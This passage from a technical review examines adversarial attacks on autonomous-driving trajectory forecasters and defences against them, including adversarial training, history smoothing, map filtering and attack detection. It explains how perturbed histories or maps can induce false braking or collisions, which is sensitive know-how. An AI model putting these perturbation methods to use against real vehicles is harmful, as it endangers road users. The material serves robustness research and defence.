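When a forecaster samples, the attacker also designs the perturbation using one set of random draws, while the planner receives forecasts made from another. The effect differs from the classifier case because a forecast has no decision boundary. To a first approximation, a perturbation δ changes the error of one sampled future by ‖g‖‖δ‖ cos α, where g is now the gradient of that error and α is the angle between g and δ. A poorly aimed perturbation therefore still adds some error to the forecast, whereas it may leave a classifier's output unchanged. If the error can grow by 4 metres per metre of perturbation, half a metre in the best direction adds 2 metres, and half a metre at 60 degrees to that direction adds 1 metre.

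A threshold brings the boundary back. Suppose a sampled future counts as a miss when its error exceeds 2 metres, and its current error is 0.8 metres. With the same gradient, it remains a hit as long as

‖δ‖ < (2 − 0.8) / (4 cos α)

This limit is 0.3 metres for a perfectly aimed attack and 0.6 metres for one aimed 60 degrees off. The angle could therefore matter more for miss rates and collisions than for ADE.

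When the defender reports the mean error over all samples, it doesn't matter that averaging hides the weaknesses of individual draws. The gradient of the mean error is the average of the gradients for each draw, so an attacker who averages over enough draws gets the locally best direction for raising the reported error. Another direction may raise the error of one sampled future faster, but following it would raise the mean more slowly.

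A classifier averages its samples into one answer, whereas a forecaster passes them on as a set. Däubener and Fischer's finding about prediction samples therefore holds for the mean error but not for the best-of-K error, which falls as K grows even though the attack remains just as effective on each sample. More samples may even make a cautious planner easier to disturb. If an attack makes 5 percent of sampled futures cross the car's path, at least one crossing will appear in 23 percent of forecasts with 5 samples and in 64 percent with 20. A planner that brakes for any predicted crossing would therefore brake far more often with the larger set.

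Averaging over modes can also hide an effective attack. Suppose a perturbation raises the error of the "straight" samples by 4 metres per metre of perturbation and lowers that of equally many "right turn" samples by the same amount. The gradient of the mean error in that direction is zero, even though the perturbation helps an attacker who intends to go straight and needs to spoil only the "straight" samples. Selecting those samples, much as *DiffHammer* selects vulnerable purifications, would give the attacker a useful gradient.

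Adding dropout or noise to a classifier often reduces its accuracy only slightly. A forecaster's samples, however, are supposed to spread as widely as the real uncertainty about the future, so extra noise can make the forecast worse. If a car's final position has a standard deviation of 1 metre and a perfect forecast is widened to 3 metres, the expected energy score worsens from 0.56 to 0.83 metres even without an attack. A well-calibrated forecaster also has little randomness where the future is nearly certain, so any protection would be weakest there. Most of the leading driving models don't sample at all, so they have no such protection.

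The best direct evidence comes from Cao and colleagues. Their deterministic-path attack ignores the random draws but still more than quadrupled AgentFormer's best-of-five error, so the sampling can't have protected that model much.

Repetition also favours the attacker. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (2023) recommends avoiding randomness in defences whenever possible, because an attacker who can keep trying needs only one favourable draw. A forecaster that runs ten times a second makes 30 forecasts in three seconds. If an attack succeeds on 10 percent of independent draws, there is a 96 percent chance that at least one of those forecasts will be badly wrong. One bad forecast may do no harm if the next corrects it, so the risk depends on how quickly the planner reacts.

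### Checks for a weak attack

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) gives a checklist for tests of defences, with a warning against following it mechanically. Together with the warning signs that Athalye and colleagues list, it suggests these checks for a forecaster that samples:

1. **Fix the randomness.** Attack the forecaster with one known set of draws and score it on the same set. If even this attack fails, the attack itself is probably faulty. If it succeeds and the ordinary attack fails, the apparent robustness depends on hiding the draws.
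2. **Use more draws.** Increase the number of draws per step, for instance from 1 to 10 to 100, until the error stops rising. Score the finished perturbation on many new draws.
3. **Take more steps.** Doubling the number of steps should not increase the damage. If it does, the attack hasn't converged. It also helps to start from several random perturbations and to try different step sizes.
4. **Check the gradient.** Backpropagate through the full model if possible, including every denoising step of a diffusion forecaster.
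5. **Widen the budget.** A larger perturbation should do more damage. The roundabout tests in which errors were almost the same at 0.25 and 1 metre fail this check, so they need an explanation before anyone uses them to rank models.
6. **Try attacks without gradients.** If one of them beats PGD, the gradient is misleading. The opposite result proves less, since the 2019 checklist warns that such attacks do poorly on randomised models. Plain random search is much more informative for forecasters than for pictures. A nuScenes history has eight coordinates, so 100,000 trials are equivalent to a grid with about four values per coordinate. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 values.
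7. **Transfer an attack from a deterministic copy.** Compute the perturbation with the deterministic-path attack and score it on sampled futures from the real model. If it does more damage than the direct attack, random gradients were holding the direct attack back. A separately trained forecaster of the same kind can serve as a second source of attacks.
8. **Report the worst attack for each scene.** Averaging each attack over the whole dataset and then picking the strongest can hide scenes in which a generally weaker attack did more damage. To avoid rewarding lucky draws, compare the attacks by their average error over many new draws.

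## How must adversarial training change for a generative forecaster?

If the attack used in training is weak, the model learns to resist harmless perturbations but remains vulnerable to damaging ones. Plain adversarial training had roughly this effect when Cao and colleagues applied it to AgentFormer, a CVAE, on nuScenes. With an attacker who could move every coordinate of the history by 1 metre, it reduced the ADE only from 8.57 metres to 6.81. It also raised the ADE on clean histories from 1.86 metres to 2.56, making forecasts less accurate in ordinary traffic.

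Plain adversarial training uses the forecaster's entire training loss, L_total, in the usual min-max problem. For a CVAE, L_total is the sum of the reconstruction error, the KL divergence and the error of the best of K samples. For a conditional GAN, it is the sum of the best-of-K error and the discriminator-based loss. Cao and colleagues call their corrected version of this method RobustTraj.

### Why the plain method fails

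The inner problem contains random draws of Z, which make the gradients noisy, so PGD finds poor perturbations. The model then trains on histories that are only slightly harder than clean ones.

The training data also keep changing, because each update alters the model and the attack then finds different perturbations, which shifts the distribution of X + δ. Classifiers face the same problem, but they output only one label per image, whereas a generative forecaster has to learn a distribution of futures for each history. Cao and colleagues argue that a shifting input distribution often destabilises this learning.

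Finally, the model may learn to ignore the history. During training, a CVAE gets Z from a network that sees the true future, so the decoder can rebuild that future from Z alone. Normally the KL divergence discourages this by penalising any information in Z that cannot be predicted from the history. But once attacks have made the history unreliable, the decoder has to get that information from Z. In the extreme case, p(Y|X,Z) becomes p(Y|Z), and the forecaster generates plausible traffic unrelated to the car in question.

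Relying less on a noisy history is partly correct. If cars' speeds have a standard deviation of s and the measured speed has an independent error with standard deviation n, the best linear estimate of a car's speed gives the measurement a weight of s²/(s² + n²) and gives the average speed the remaining weight. With s = 3 m/s, the measurement's weight is 0.5 when n is 3 m/s and 0.1 when n is 9 m/s. Relying less on the history becomes harmful when a model trained only on noisy histories gives clean ones the same low weight.

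### How good is the evidence for lost conditioning?

Cao and colleagues demonstrated the effect on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. They divided each picture into quadrants and trained a CVAE to generate the other three from the top-left one, which stands in for the history. They trained one model on clean quadrants and others on quadrants with salt-and-pepper noise (random black and white pixels) or adversarial perturbations. They then generated ten completions for each of 10,000 test pictures and classified them with a digit classifier that had 99 percent accuracy. The score was the classifier's average confidence that a completion showed the same digit as the original picture.

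The model trained on clean quadrants produced digits that matched them. After training on adversarial noise, the digit depended on Z and hardly on the quadrant. The score fell as either kind of noise increased, but an adversarial limit of 0.1 was enough to make the model's output stop depending on its input.

The adversarial result is more informative than the noise result. Heavy salt-and-pepper noise destroys most of the information in a quadrant, so a good model should ignore that quadrant. An adversarial perturbation of 0.1, presumably a tenth of the range from black to white, leaves the pen strokes visible, yet the model stopped using them. This is good evidence that the failure can happen in a CVAE.

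It is weaker evidence about forecasters, because a quadrant has 196 pixels while a nuScenes history has eight coordinates, and Cao and colleagues did not repeat the measurement on AgentFormer. Their main score couldn't have revealed the problem either. Suppose cars on a straight road travel at steady speeds spread evenly between 0 and 10 m/s. A forecaster that ignores the history and always predicts 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 m/s has a best-of-five ADE of only 1.6 metres over six seconds, although the average error of its five trajectories is nearly 11 metres. A direct test would be to swap the histories of two cars and check whether the forecasts change accordingly.

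They also give a mathematical argument. The encoder f turns the history into a context vector, f(X), which the decoder uses. Its Lipschitz constant is the most that it can stretch a change in its input:

L = sup ‖f(X + δ) − f(X)‖ / ‖δ‖

If nothing bounds L during training, then for any history X and any number η there is a pair (δ, f) with

‖f(X + δ) − f(X)‖ ≥ η

A shift of half a metre in the history could therefore become an arbitrarily large disturbance in the context.

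The lemma is true, but it shows only that some network would behave this way, such as f(x) = ax with a large a. It doesn't show that training moves towards such a network. A large disturbance also doesn't necessarily hide information. f(x) = ax multiplies the disturbance and the differences between clean histories by the same factor, so a decoder that divides by a gives exactly the same forecast as it would without the scaling. The size of the disturbance matters only relative to those differences, and the lemma doesn't compare the two.

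### The repaired objective

At every update, RobustTraj computes δ with the deterministic-path attack, which has no randomness in its gradient. It then adjusts the model:

θ, φ = argmin of L_total(X + δ, Y) + L_total(X, Y) + β ‖f(X + δ) − f(X)‖

Here θ denotes the forecaster's parameters. In a CVAE, φ denotes the parameters of the network that infers Z from the true future during training.

The model still trains on the full generative loss, L_total(X + δ, Y), with its random draws. The single path is only for finding δ. If the model trained on that path alone, it would learn nothing about the other modes and would drift towards the average trajectory.

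The term L_total(X, Y) is the same loss on clean histories. Their distribution stays fixed while the attacked histories change, so this term gives the model a stable target. It also penalizes the model for ignoring the history, because a clean history is informative.

The penalty β ‖f(X + δ) − f(X)‖ keeps the encoded history from moving much under attack. But an encoder can lower the penalty by shrinking all its outputs while the decoder scales them back up, which leaves the forecasts just as fragile. It can also reduce the penalty to zero by giving every history the same context, which is the failure the penalty is supposed to prevent. Only the prediction losses discourage this.

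Cao and colleagues' tests of β are consistent with that concern. They used a smaller AgentFormer with no map and one transformer layer instead of two. As β increased from 0.01 to 10, the clean ADE rose steadily from 2.19 to 2.57 metres. The attacked ADE was 3.91 metres at β = 0.01, fell to its lowest value of 3.76 at β = 0.1, which they chose, and didn't improve with heavier penalties.

They also use a vehicle model to enlarge the training set. For each road user in a scene, the procedure picks a direction at random (forwards, backwards, left or right) and adjusts acceleration and curvature to move the recorded trajectory that way. A second term in its loss, the average of 1/(distance + 1) over the other road users, discourages collisions, and a limit on the deviation keeps cars in their lanes. This produces varied paths that cars could drive. During training, the attack perturbs these paths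 as well as the recorded ones.

### Results on nuScenes

The inner attack takes two PGD steps. One step gave worse results, and more than two made little difference, which Cao and colleagues attribute to their adaptive step sizes. The test attack takes 20 steps, enough for it to converge, and the score is the best of five samples. The clean column has two figures for each form of adversarial training because a separate model was trained with each budget.

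| Forecaster | Training | Clean ADE (m) | Attacked ADE, 0.5 m budget | Attacked ADE, 1 m budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentFormer | Ordinary | 1.86 | 5.09 | 8.57 |
| AgentFormer | Plain adversarial | 2.52, 2.56 | 3.81 | 6.81 |
| AgentFormer | RobustTraj | 1.91, 1.95 | 2.73 | 2.86 |
| Social GAN | Ordinary | 4.80 | 10.52 | 20.15 |
| Social GAN | Plain adversarial | 6.43, 6.55 | 8.34 | 14.63 |
| Social GAN | RobustTraj | 4.95, 5.07 | 5.20 | 6.94 |

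RobustTraj cut AgentFormer's error under attack by 46 percent at the smaller attack budget and by two thirds at the larger one, but raised its error on unattacked inputs by 3 to 5 percent. Five other defences filter the history or add attacked examples to the training data, and the best of them had errors under attack of 4.14 and 6.62 metres at the two budgets. Plain adversarial training had an error slightly above 6.62 metres at the larger budget.

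The miss rate improved less. At the 1-metre budget, RobustTraj lowered it from 88 to 51 percent, so in about half of cases still none of the five trajectories came close enough to the actual path. The share of predictions that left the road fell from 30 to 7 percent.

RobustTraj also prevented all ten collisions that the attack on consecutive frames had caused when a planner relied on the ordinary AgentFormer. The strongest rival defence failed to prevent the crash in at least one of these scenes. The result is encouraging, but the test used scenes in which the ordinary model was already known to lead to a crash, and no failures in ten trials is statistically compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 26 percent. The other vehicles also replayed their recorded movements, so they didn't react to the self-driving car.

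### Which changes matter most

Cao and colleagues added the parts one at a time to the smaller AgentFormer.

| Training | Clean ADE, 0.5 and 1 m budgets | Attacked ADE, 0.5 and 1 m budgets |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2.05, 2.05 | 6.86, 11.53 |
| Plain adversarial | 2.75, 2.78 | 5.44, 9.20 |
| Deterministic-path attack | 2.61, 2.55 | 3.88, 4.35 |
| Adding the penalty on the encoded history | 2.29, 2.31 | 3.76, 4.28 |
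| Adding clean data | 2.23, 2.19 | 3.71, 3.83 |
| Adding augmentation | 2.14, 2.11 | 3.69, 3.82 |

Changing the attack accounts for about nine tenths of the gain in robustness over the plain method at both budgets. Part of this gain could come from testing with the same attack used in training. But training with the latent and context attacks, which differ from the test attack and are weaker against an ordinary model, also brought the error at the 1-metre budget below 5 metres. All three attacks avoid sampling, so the comparison strongly supports the claim that noisy gradients were the main reason the plain method was not robust.

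The other three parts mostly restore clean accuracy. They produce 77 percent of the improvement in clean error at the smaller budget and 66 percent at the larger one, while the augmentation changes the attacked error by only 1 or 2 centimetres. This fits the account of lost conditioning but doesn't confirm it, because training on clean data would improve clean accuracy under almost any explanation.

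### Limits of the tests

The main test attack has the same objective as the training attack and differs only in its number of steps. Cao and colleagues therefore also tested the models against the earlier attack by Zhang, Hu and colleagues. At 1 metre, AgentFormer's ADE was 3.34 metres with ordinary training, 3.52 with plain adversarial training and 2.21 with RobustTraj. RobustTraj's gain therefore carried over to this attack, while plain adversarial training was worse than no defence.

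However, the earlier attack is also much weaker. Cao and colleagues report no results for an attack that averages gradients over many draws of Z, or for one that targets the forecast's spread or mode probabilities. A model trained against attacks on the mean path could have learned to keep that path stable while other samples remain easy to move.

One reason to want such a test is that AgentFormer's attacked error rises only from 2.73 to 2.86 metres when the budget doubles. Suppose a car travels at a steady 10 m/s, and an attacker moves its oldest recorded position back by 1 metre, its newest forward by 1 metre and the two between them in proportion. The car then appears to travel at 11.3 m/s. A second car, 2 metres ahead of the first, travels at 12.7 m/s, and the opposite perturbation gives it the same history. The forecaster must output the same forecast for both cars, but their true positions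 over the next six seconds are 10.7 metres apart on average. A single predicted trajectory therefore has an ADE of at least 5.3 metres, averaged over the two cars, whatever the training method. With a 0.5-metre budget, this minimum is 2.7 metres.

Five trajectories can cover both cars' futures, so the limit doesn't apply to the best-of-five error. RobustTraj may have learned to spread its samples when the history is ambiguous, which would be sensible, or the attack may have missed perturbations of this kind. The mean error over all samples would help distinguish these explanations, since a value far below the limit would suggest a weak attack. The limit for real traffic is probably lower than in this example, because many cars are parked or moving slowly.

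The perturbations are simple shifts in position. At two positions per second, a 1-metre budget lets an attacker change the apparent acceleration by up to 16 m/s² along each axis, so some training histories are impossible to drive. The method also pairs every attacked history with the recorded future, which teaches the forecaster to ignore the change in the history. That is correct for tracking errors but wrong when a driver really has changed speed.

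Cao and colleagues leave flow-based forecasters to future work and don't test diffusion models. The clean-data term and the penalty would carry over directly to any forecaster with a history encoder. The inner attack would not carry over directly, because the zero noise it uses may be a very unusual input for a flow or a diffusion chain.

### Adding driving knowledge to the latent space

Adversarial training can teach a classifier to keep the correct label under attack, but a trajectory has no class label, only a list of positions. Jiao, Liu and colleagues (2022) address this in *Semi-supervised Semantics-guided Adversarial Training for Robust Trajectory Prediction*. Their method, SSAT, gives parts of the latent vector a fixed meaning, so that adversarial training can correct the model's interpretation of the manoeuvre as well as its predicted positions.

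The model is an adversarial autoencoder. Despite its name, it has nothing to do with attacks on the input: "adversarial" refers to discriminators that push each part of the latent vector towards a chosen distribution. The vector has three parts:

- One number stands for time headway, the time between one vehicle passing a point and the next vehicle passing it. Its logarithm follows a normal distribution with mean 0.0682 and standard deviation 0.647, which Jiao and colleagues estimated from the first Argoverse dataset. The median headway is therefore about 1.1 seconds.
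- A choice among three classes stands for the manoeuvre: going forward, turning or changing lane to the left, or doing so to the right.
- The remaining numbers follow Gaussian distributions and carry everything else.

Headway has a true value only if there is a vehicle in front, and only some drivers show a clear intention for long enough to receive a manoeuvre label. When labels exist, training adds the loss

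L_semi = −Σ g_lat log z_lat + (g_lon − z_lon)²

where z_lat and z_lon are the latent values under attack, and g_lat and g_lon are the labels from the unaltered drive. When labels are missing, only the discriminators shape the latent vector. Training perturbs one vehicle at a time by PGD and uses the result only if the forecast error passes a threshold. If the attack has also changed the predicted manoeuvre, L_semi receives a larger weight, so the model corrects the manoeuvre before the finer details of the path.

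Jiao and colleagues added this structure to LaneGCN, a graph-network forecaster, and limited the perturbation to 1 metre. They used the attack on ADE, one that pushes the forecast sideways and one that pushes it lengthways. The figures below are averages over models trained on each of the three attacks.

| Dataset and training | Clean ADE (m) | ADE attack: ADE (m) | Lateral attack: lateral error (m) | Longitudinal attack: longitudinal error (m) |
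|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argoverse 1, ordinary | 1.43 | 5.17 | 1.66 | 3.78 |
| Argoverse 1, plain adversarial | 1.67 | 3.79 | 0.67 | 2.44 |
| Argoverse 1, SSAT | 1.75 | 3.51 | 0.61 | 1.76 |
| Argoverse 2, ordinary | 0.79 | 4.52 | 1.27 | 3.17 |
| Argoverse 2, plain adversarial | 1.06 | 3.67 | 0.64 | 1.89 |
| Argoverse 2, SSAT | 1.20 | 2.67 | 0.53 | 1.44 |

SSAT was more robust than plain adversarial training in every column, but less accurate on clean histories. On Argoverse 2, its clean error was 52 percent higher than the ordinary model's. Mixing clean and attacked scenes during training reduced clean ADE on that dataset from 1.20 to 1.07 metres, but raised ADE under attack from 2.67 to 3.33 metres.

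SSAT reduced error under attacks that the model did not train on. After training on the ADE attack alone, the longitudinal error under a longitudinal attack was 2.66 metres with the plain method and 1.45 with SSAT. A version of SSAT with no labels reached 1.49, so most of this gain came from the structure of the latent space and very little from the labels. Other gains were smaller. For example, after training on the longitudinal attack, the ADE under an ADE attack was 3.33 metres with the plain method and 3.28 with SSAT.

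These "unseen" attacks are still fairly similar to the training attack. All three use PGD with the same perturbation limit and differ only in the error they maximise. The results show that SSAT transfers better between attack goals, but they don't cover attacks on consecutive frames or altered sensor data.

### Work since 2023

Few researchers have built directly on these two methods. In their 2025 review, Yan and Yin list RobustTraj, SSAT and a defence based on causal inference. In their 2026 paper on smoothing, Schumann and colleagues describe systematic defences for trajectory forecasters as largely unexplored, and they compare their method only with undefended models. Researchers seem not to have published work on adversarially training a diffusion, flow or token-based motion forecaster, or on testing RobustTraj on the winner-take-all models that now lead the benchmarks. Those winner-take-all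 models have no latent draw to replace, so they don't need the change that most improved AgentFormer's robustness.

More work has gone into complete driving systems. In *Module-wise Adaptive Adversarial Training for End-to-end Autonomous Driving*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained two networks, UniAD and VAD, that plan a path from camera images and forecast other vehicles' motion as an intermediate step. They perturbed both the images and the data passed between internal modules, choosing every perturbation to raise the summed loss of all modules. When they trained with only one kind of perturbation, the most helpful was the one between tracking and motion forecasting, which is the closest equivalent of a perturbed history.

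Training UniAD with the new method cut the planned path's average error over three seconds under AutoAttack, a strong standard attack, from 2.55 to 1.78 metres, compared with 2.31 for ordinary PGD training. It also raised the error without an attack from 1.08 to 1.28 metres. An attack designed for the new method, which perturbs every module to damage the plan, was far more harmful than AutoAttack. Training cut the error under that attack by 58 percent, to about 2.5 metres.

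The VAD results are much less convincing. After adversarial training, VAD's error on clean images rose from 0.73 to 1.08 metres, while its error under one PGD attack fell only from 0.93 to 0.89 metres. The trained model did better under attack than on clean images, which suggests the attack wasn't working.

For flow matching, the nearest successor comes from robotics. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *RobustVLA*, fine-tuned π0, a model that generates a robot arm's movements from camera images and instructions. For perturbed inputs, their objective is

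min over θ of L(o) + λ max over ω of E‖v(A_τ, ω(o)) − u‖²

where L(o) is the ordinary loss on the clean input o, ω(o) is the perturbed input, v is the network's velocity field at a partly denoised movement A_τ, and u is the velocity it should output. As in RobustTraj, one term anchors the model to clean data and another trains it on the worst perturbation found. A further term perturbs the target movements. Average success over 17 kinds of disturbance rose from 62.6 to 76.6 percent, and clean success fell only from 96.0 to 95.5. Training on randomly chosen input disturbances gave no gain, at 61.8 percent.

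The tests used disturbances such as sensor noise, rotated images and reworded instructions, so they measure general robustness more than resistance to a gradient attack. It is also unclear whether the inner attack would be strong enough for a forecaster. Guo and colleagues found a correlation of −0.95 between the flow-matching loss and the success rate. Yet in the driving tests by Bouzidi and colleagues, an attack that raised a similar internal loss did less damage than one aimed at the planned path. Both findings can hold, because a loss can correlate with overall performance even when following its gradient produces a weak attack. A flow-based version of RobustTraj would therefore do better to attack the finished trajectory, though this would take more computation.

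Another line of research trains the self-driving car's policy against dangerous scenes instead of training a forecaster against altered histories. *Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation through Test-Time Preference Alignment* (2025) gives the problem as

max over π of min over f in F of E[R]

where π is the driving policy, f is the simulated environment, F is the set of feasible environments and R is the driving reward. The generator creates new scenes against the latest policy, just as PGD recomputes δ. In *From Attacks to Curricula* (2026), scenes that the policy had some chance of solving were better training material than unconstrained ones. The full method reached the target crash rate in 41 percent fewer steps than ordinary adversarial training, and its final crash rate was 26 percent lower. This approach avoids the problem of the recorded future, because the simulated car actually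 drives the altered path and the policy experiences what follows. But it measures only how well the car drives, so a cautious policy could score well with a poor forecast.

Newer planners also have weaknesses that RobustTraj doesn't address. Bouzidi and colleagues attacked four generative planners that choose from a fixed set of candidate paths, and cut their driving scores by 39 to 80 percent. The attack succeeds because the top two candidates often have similar scores, so a small change in the image can reverse their order. It doesn't depend on the random draws of Z.

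The size of the training set may matter as much as the training method. In the *STEP* tests on roundabouts, Schumann and colleagues found that three of four forecasters degraded less under attack when trained on the larger and more varied Argoverse 2 data. The fourth, ADAPT, was fairly robust anyway. Cao and colleagues trained only on nuScenes, so it is unknown how much of RobustTraj's advantage would remain for a model trained on far more driving data.

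## Which defences work at prediction time?

Adversarial training changes a forecaster's parameters. Other defences leave the trained model alone and clean up its input, check for suspicious histories, or combine forecasts from several versions of the same history. *Robustness in trajectory prediction for autonomous vehicles*, a survey by Hagenus, Mathiesen and colleagues (2024), found no papers that made a forecaster more robust by modifying it after training, for instance by pruning its parameters, although work on the inputs had already begun.

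### Smoothing the history

In their study of attacks by a nearby driver, Zhang and colleagues noticed that the attacked histories kept changing acceleration, which ordinary driving rarely does. Their filter replaces each position by the mean of itself and its two neighbours:

s′ᵢ = (sᵢ₋₁ + sᵢ + sᵢ₊₁) / 3

If an attacker shifts three successive positions 0.6 metres left, right and left, the filter shrinks the middle displacement to 0.2 metres. The filter leaves a steady leftward drift unchanged, because the middle of three evenly spaced points is already their mean.

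The filter also distorts some histories that have not been attacked. Apolloscape, the dataset for these tests, has two positions per second. When a car brakes at 4 m/s², the filter moves each position except the newest back by a third of a metre. It leaves the newest unchanged because no position follows it. The last step therefore becomes a third of a metre too long, and the braking car appears to be going 0.67 m/s faster than it was.

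Zhang and colleagues also tried data augmentation, which adds random perturbations to half the training trajectories. These perturbations obey the same physical limits as the attack but need no gradients, so they take little extra computation. The table gives average changes in error for three forecasters.

| Defence | Error under attack | Error on clean histories |
|---|---|---|
| Augmentation, with smoothing in training and testing | −26% | +11% |
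| Smoothing every history, in testing only | −13% | +28% |
| Smoothing only the histories that a detector flags | −12% | +6% |

The paper's introduction reports a 28 percent reduction under attack, instead of 26 percent. Smoothing only at test time reduces clean accuracy the most because the forecaster never trained on smoothed histories.

Zhang and colleagues tested the filter against an attacker who knew about it. The attacker applied the filter to every forecast and optimised the attack by computing gradients through the averaging, which is differentiable. The gains in the table are therefore modest, but they don't depend on keeping the filter secret.

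Cao and colleagues repeated the comparison on nuScenes with AgentFormer and Social GAN, using their deterministic-path attack. Smoothing at test time cut the attacked ADE by 13 to 14 percent and raised the clean ADE by 28 to 30 percent, almost exactly as before. The estimate is fairly trustworthy because it held across different models, data and attacks. But smoothing gives little protection. At the 1-metre budget, AgentFormer's attacked ADE was still 7.44 metres with smoothing, compared with 2.86 metres with RobustTraj.

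Results vary more in individual scenes. In the fake lane change, the training-time defences reduced the sideways deviation from 1.27 to 0.91 metres and the required braking from 12 to 6 m/s². In another scene, Zhang and colleagues used the attack to hide a real lane change, and the self-driving car recognised it 2.5 seconds late. The defence didn't help there, because the altered path was already smooth.

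### Filtering the map

An attacker can also alter the map instead of the history. Zheng, Ying and colleagues, in *Robustness of Trajectory Prediction Models Under Map-Based Attacks*, assume the attacker can modify maps on the server the car downloads them from. Their strongest attack raised the ADE of four forecasters by 42 to 87 percent.

The forecasters Trajectron++ and AgentFormer read the map as an image whose pixels are 0 or 1. The defence filters this image with two standard operations: opening, which removes bright details smaller than 3 × 3 pixels, and closing, which removes dark ones. In ten test scenes, the attack raised Trajectron++'s average displacement error (ADE) from 1.31 to 2.05 metres, and the filter brought it back to 1.32.

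This near-complete recovery was from an attack that is easy to undo. It changed each pixel by at most 0.03, so rounding every pixel to 0 or 1 would have removed it completely. Zheng and colleagues also describe an attack that flips up to 50 whole pixels. An attacker who knew the filter could use 45 of those flips to make five 3 × 3 blocks, which would pass through the filter unchanged.

The other two forecasters store lanes as lists of points, which the attacker may move by up to 1 metre. For one of them, PGP, smoothing the points along each lane reduced the ADE under attack only from 1.35 to 1.12 metres, compared with 0.80 metres on the original map. Smoothing removes jagged errors but leaves gradual ones, as it does with histories.

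### Detecting an attacked history

A detector could limit the harm that smoothing does to ordinary histories. The best detector that Zhang and colleagues tested raises an alarm when the variance of the acceleration over the history exceeds a threshold. They compared this rule with a support vector machine, a standard classifier, that used the size and direction of the acceleration. The chance that an attacked history scored higher than a normal one was 84 to 88 percent for the rule and 75 to 79 percent for the classifier. They fitted both detectors on randomly perturbed histories instead of attacked ones, so neither could overfit to one attack.

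At the chosen threshold, the rule caught 88 percent of attacked histories and wrongly flagged 27 percent of normal ones. Because the defence smooths only the histories that the rule flags, it keeps most of the benefit of smoothing and avoids most of the drawbacks, which explains the last row of the table above.

A car can smooth a history whenever the detector flags one, but false alarms are too common for it to do anything drastic, such as brake, every time. If one history in 1,000 comes from an attacker, only about one alarm in 300 is genuine. With ten ordinary vehicles nearby, the detector would flag at least one of them 96 percent of the time, assuming independent errors.

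Some attacks are much easier to detect than others. On the left-turn simulator data, the position attack produced impossible accelerations that almost any threshold would catch, but the version that perturbed the controls and constrained the future kept the average acceleration below 1 m/s². An attacker who knows the detection rule can also add it to the constraints and search only among histories below the threshold. A car that drifts sideways at a constant rate has no variance in its acceleration, so a threshold on that variance would miss it.

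### Could the forecaster's uncertainty raise the alarm?

The spread of a probabilistic forecaster's samples already measures its uncertainty. If the spread grew whenever someone attacked the input history, the planner could slow down without a separate detector.

Two kinds of spread are relevant. Let ε be a little random noise added to the history. The total variance of the forecast then splits into two parts:

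Var(Ŷ) = E[Var(Ŷ|ε)] + Var(E[Ŷ|ε])

The first part is the average spread that the forecaster predicts for a single history. Training fits this spread to ordinary traffic and does nothing to make it widen on an attacked history, so the forecaster can be confident and wrong. The second part measures how far the mean forecast moves when the history changes slightly. It seems more promising, because an attack often pushes the history into a region where the forecast changes quickly.

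Suppose a forecaster predicts "straight" if a car has drifted less than 0.3 metres to the right and "right turn" otherwise. It is run on many copies of the input, each with random noise added to the drift, with a standard deviation of 0.25 metres. For a car that hasn't drifted, 12 percent of the noisy copies give "right turn". If an attacker drifts 0.35 metres to the right, the forecaster on its own confidently predicts a turn, but only 58 percent of the noisy copies do. Disagreement this large among the copies could trigger an alarm.

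An attacker who drifts by a full metre avoids it, since more than 99 percent of the copies then agree on the wrong answer. An honest driver who happens to drift by 0.3 metres sets it off. And an attacker who knows about the alarm can include it in the objective, maximising

L(X + δ, Y) − λ Var(Ŷ)

where λ sets how much error the attacker will give up to keep the forecast looking confident.

The false negative collision attack in *Realistic Adversarial Attacks for Robustness Evaluation of Trajectory Prediction Models* (Schumann, Hagenus and colleagues, 2025) would probably evade the alarm without any such change, since it already aims to leave the forecast as it was.

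In their 2026 work on smoothing, Schumann and colleagues suggest studying whether the variance of predictions across noisy copies of the input is a reliable proxy for a forecaster's uncertainty. There seems to be no published test of whether this variance, or the spread of the forecaster's own predicted distribution, can be used to detect attacks on motion forecasters. Such a test would need few resources, and its result would probably depend on the false alarm rate at busy junctions.

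### Adding noise on purpose

Randomised smoothing uses the same noisy copies to change the forecast itself. Over many copies, the smoothed distribution is

p̃(Y|X) = E[p(Y|X + ε)]

Smoothing helps if the forecaster is wrong only in small ranges of inputs. The forecaster in the example could instead be one that wrongly predicts a turn only for drifts between 0.30 and 0.40 metres. Without smoothing, an attacker who drifts by 0.35 metres fools it completely, but only 16 percent of the noisy copies land in the faulty range. If the forecaster is wrong for every drift above 0.3 metres, 58 percent of the copies are still wrong, so smoothing doesn't fix the error.

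The smoothing formula also resembles the ideal forecast for a faulty tracker, which averages over the true histories that could have produced the reported one. The two are identical if the true history differs from the reported one by Gaussian errors that are equally likely in every direction and the same size as the added noise. Smoothing is therefore a principled response to sensor errors. It is less justified if the driver really did follow the unusual path, and the noise may then hide a real change of intention.

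Schumann and colleagues tested Trajectron++ and ADAPT with 20 noisy copies per forecast, on the left-turn simulator data and the rounD roundabout recordings. They compared adding noise to the positions with adding it to the controls, and adding it only in testing with adding it in both training and testing. They used the drivable attacks described earlier, with the future constrained.

Position noise makes driving look very unrealistic. At ten positions per second, independent noise of 25 centimetres per coordinate gives an apparent acceleration with a standard deviation of about 61 m/s² along each axis. ADAPT did better with noise on the acceleration and curvature, as one might expect of a trained forecaster, because that noise gives a smooth path. But when the noise was present only in testing, Trajectron++ nearly always did better with position noise. The researchers caution that the noise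 levels may not be comparable between the two types of noise.

The table shows how much the results on rounD can differ. The attack on Trajectron++ had a limit of 0.25 metres.

| Forecaster and use of control noise | Clean ADE, original and smoothed (m) | Attacked ADE, original and smoothed (m) |
|---|---|---|
| Trajectron++, training and testing | 0.116, 0.376 | 4.989, 0.487 |
| ADAPT, testing only | 0.537, 0.494 | 0.655, 0.541 |

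Smoothing removed 90 percent of Trajectron++'s error under attack but more than tripled its error on ordinary histories. It would therefore reduce average error overall only if attackers altered more than about 5 percent of histories. With smoothing, ADAPT's error fell on both attacked and ordinary histories, though the attack had added only 12 centimetres.

Schumann and colleagues conclude that smoothing reduces clean accuracy at most marginally. That is fair for ADAPT in this comparison, but not for Trajectron++ with this setting. The error depends heavily on the amount of noise, and the lowest level, 0.25, usually gave the smallest errors. In one set of results, raising the control noise from 0.25 to 1 increased the error from under 0.7 metres to about 1.9 metres at every attack strength.

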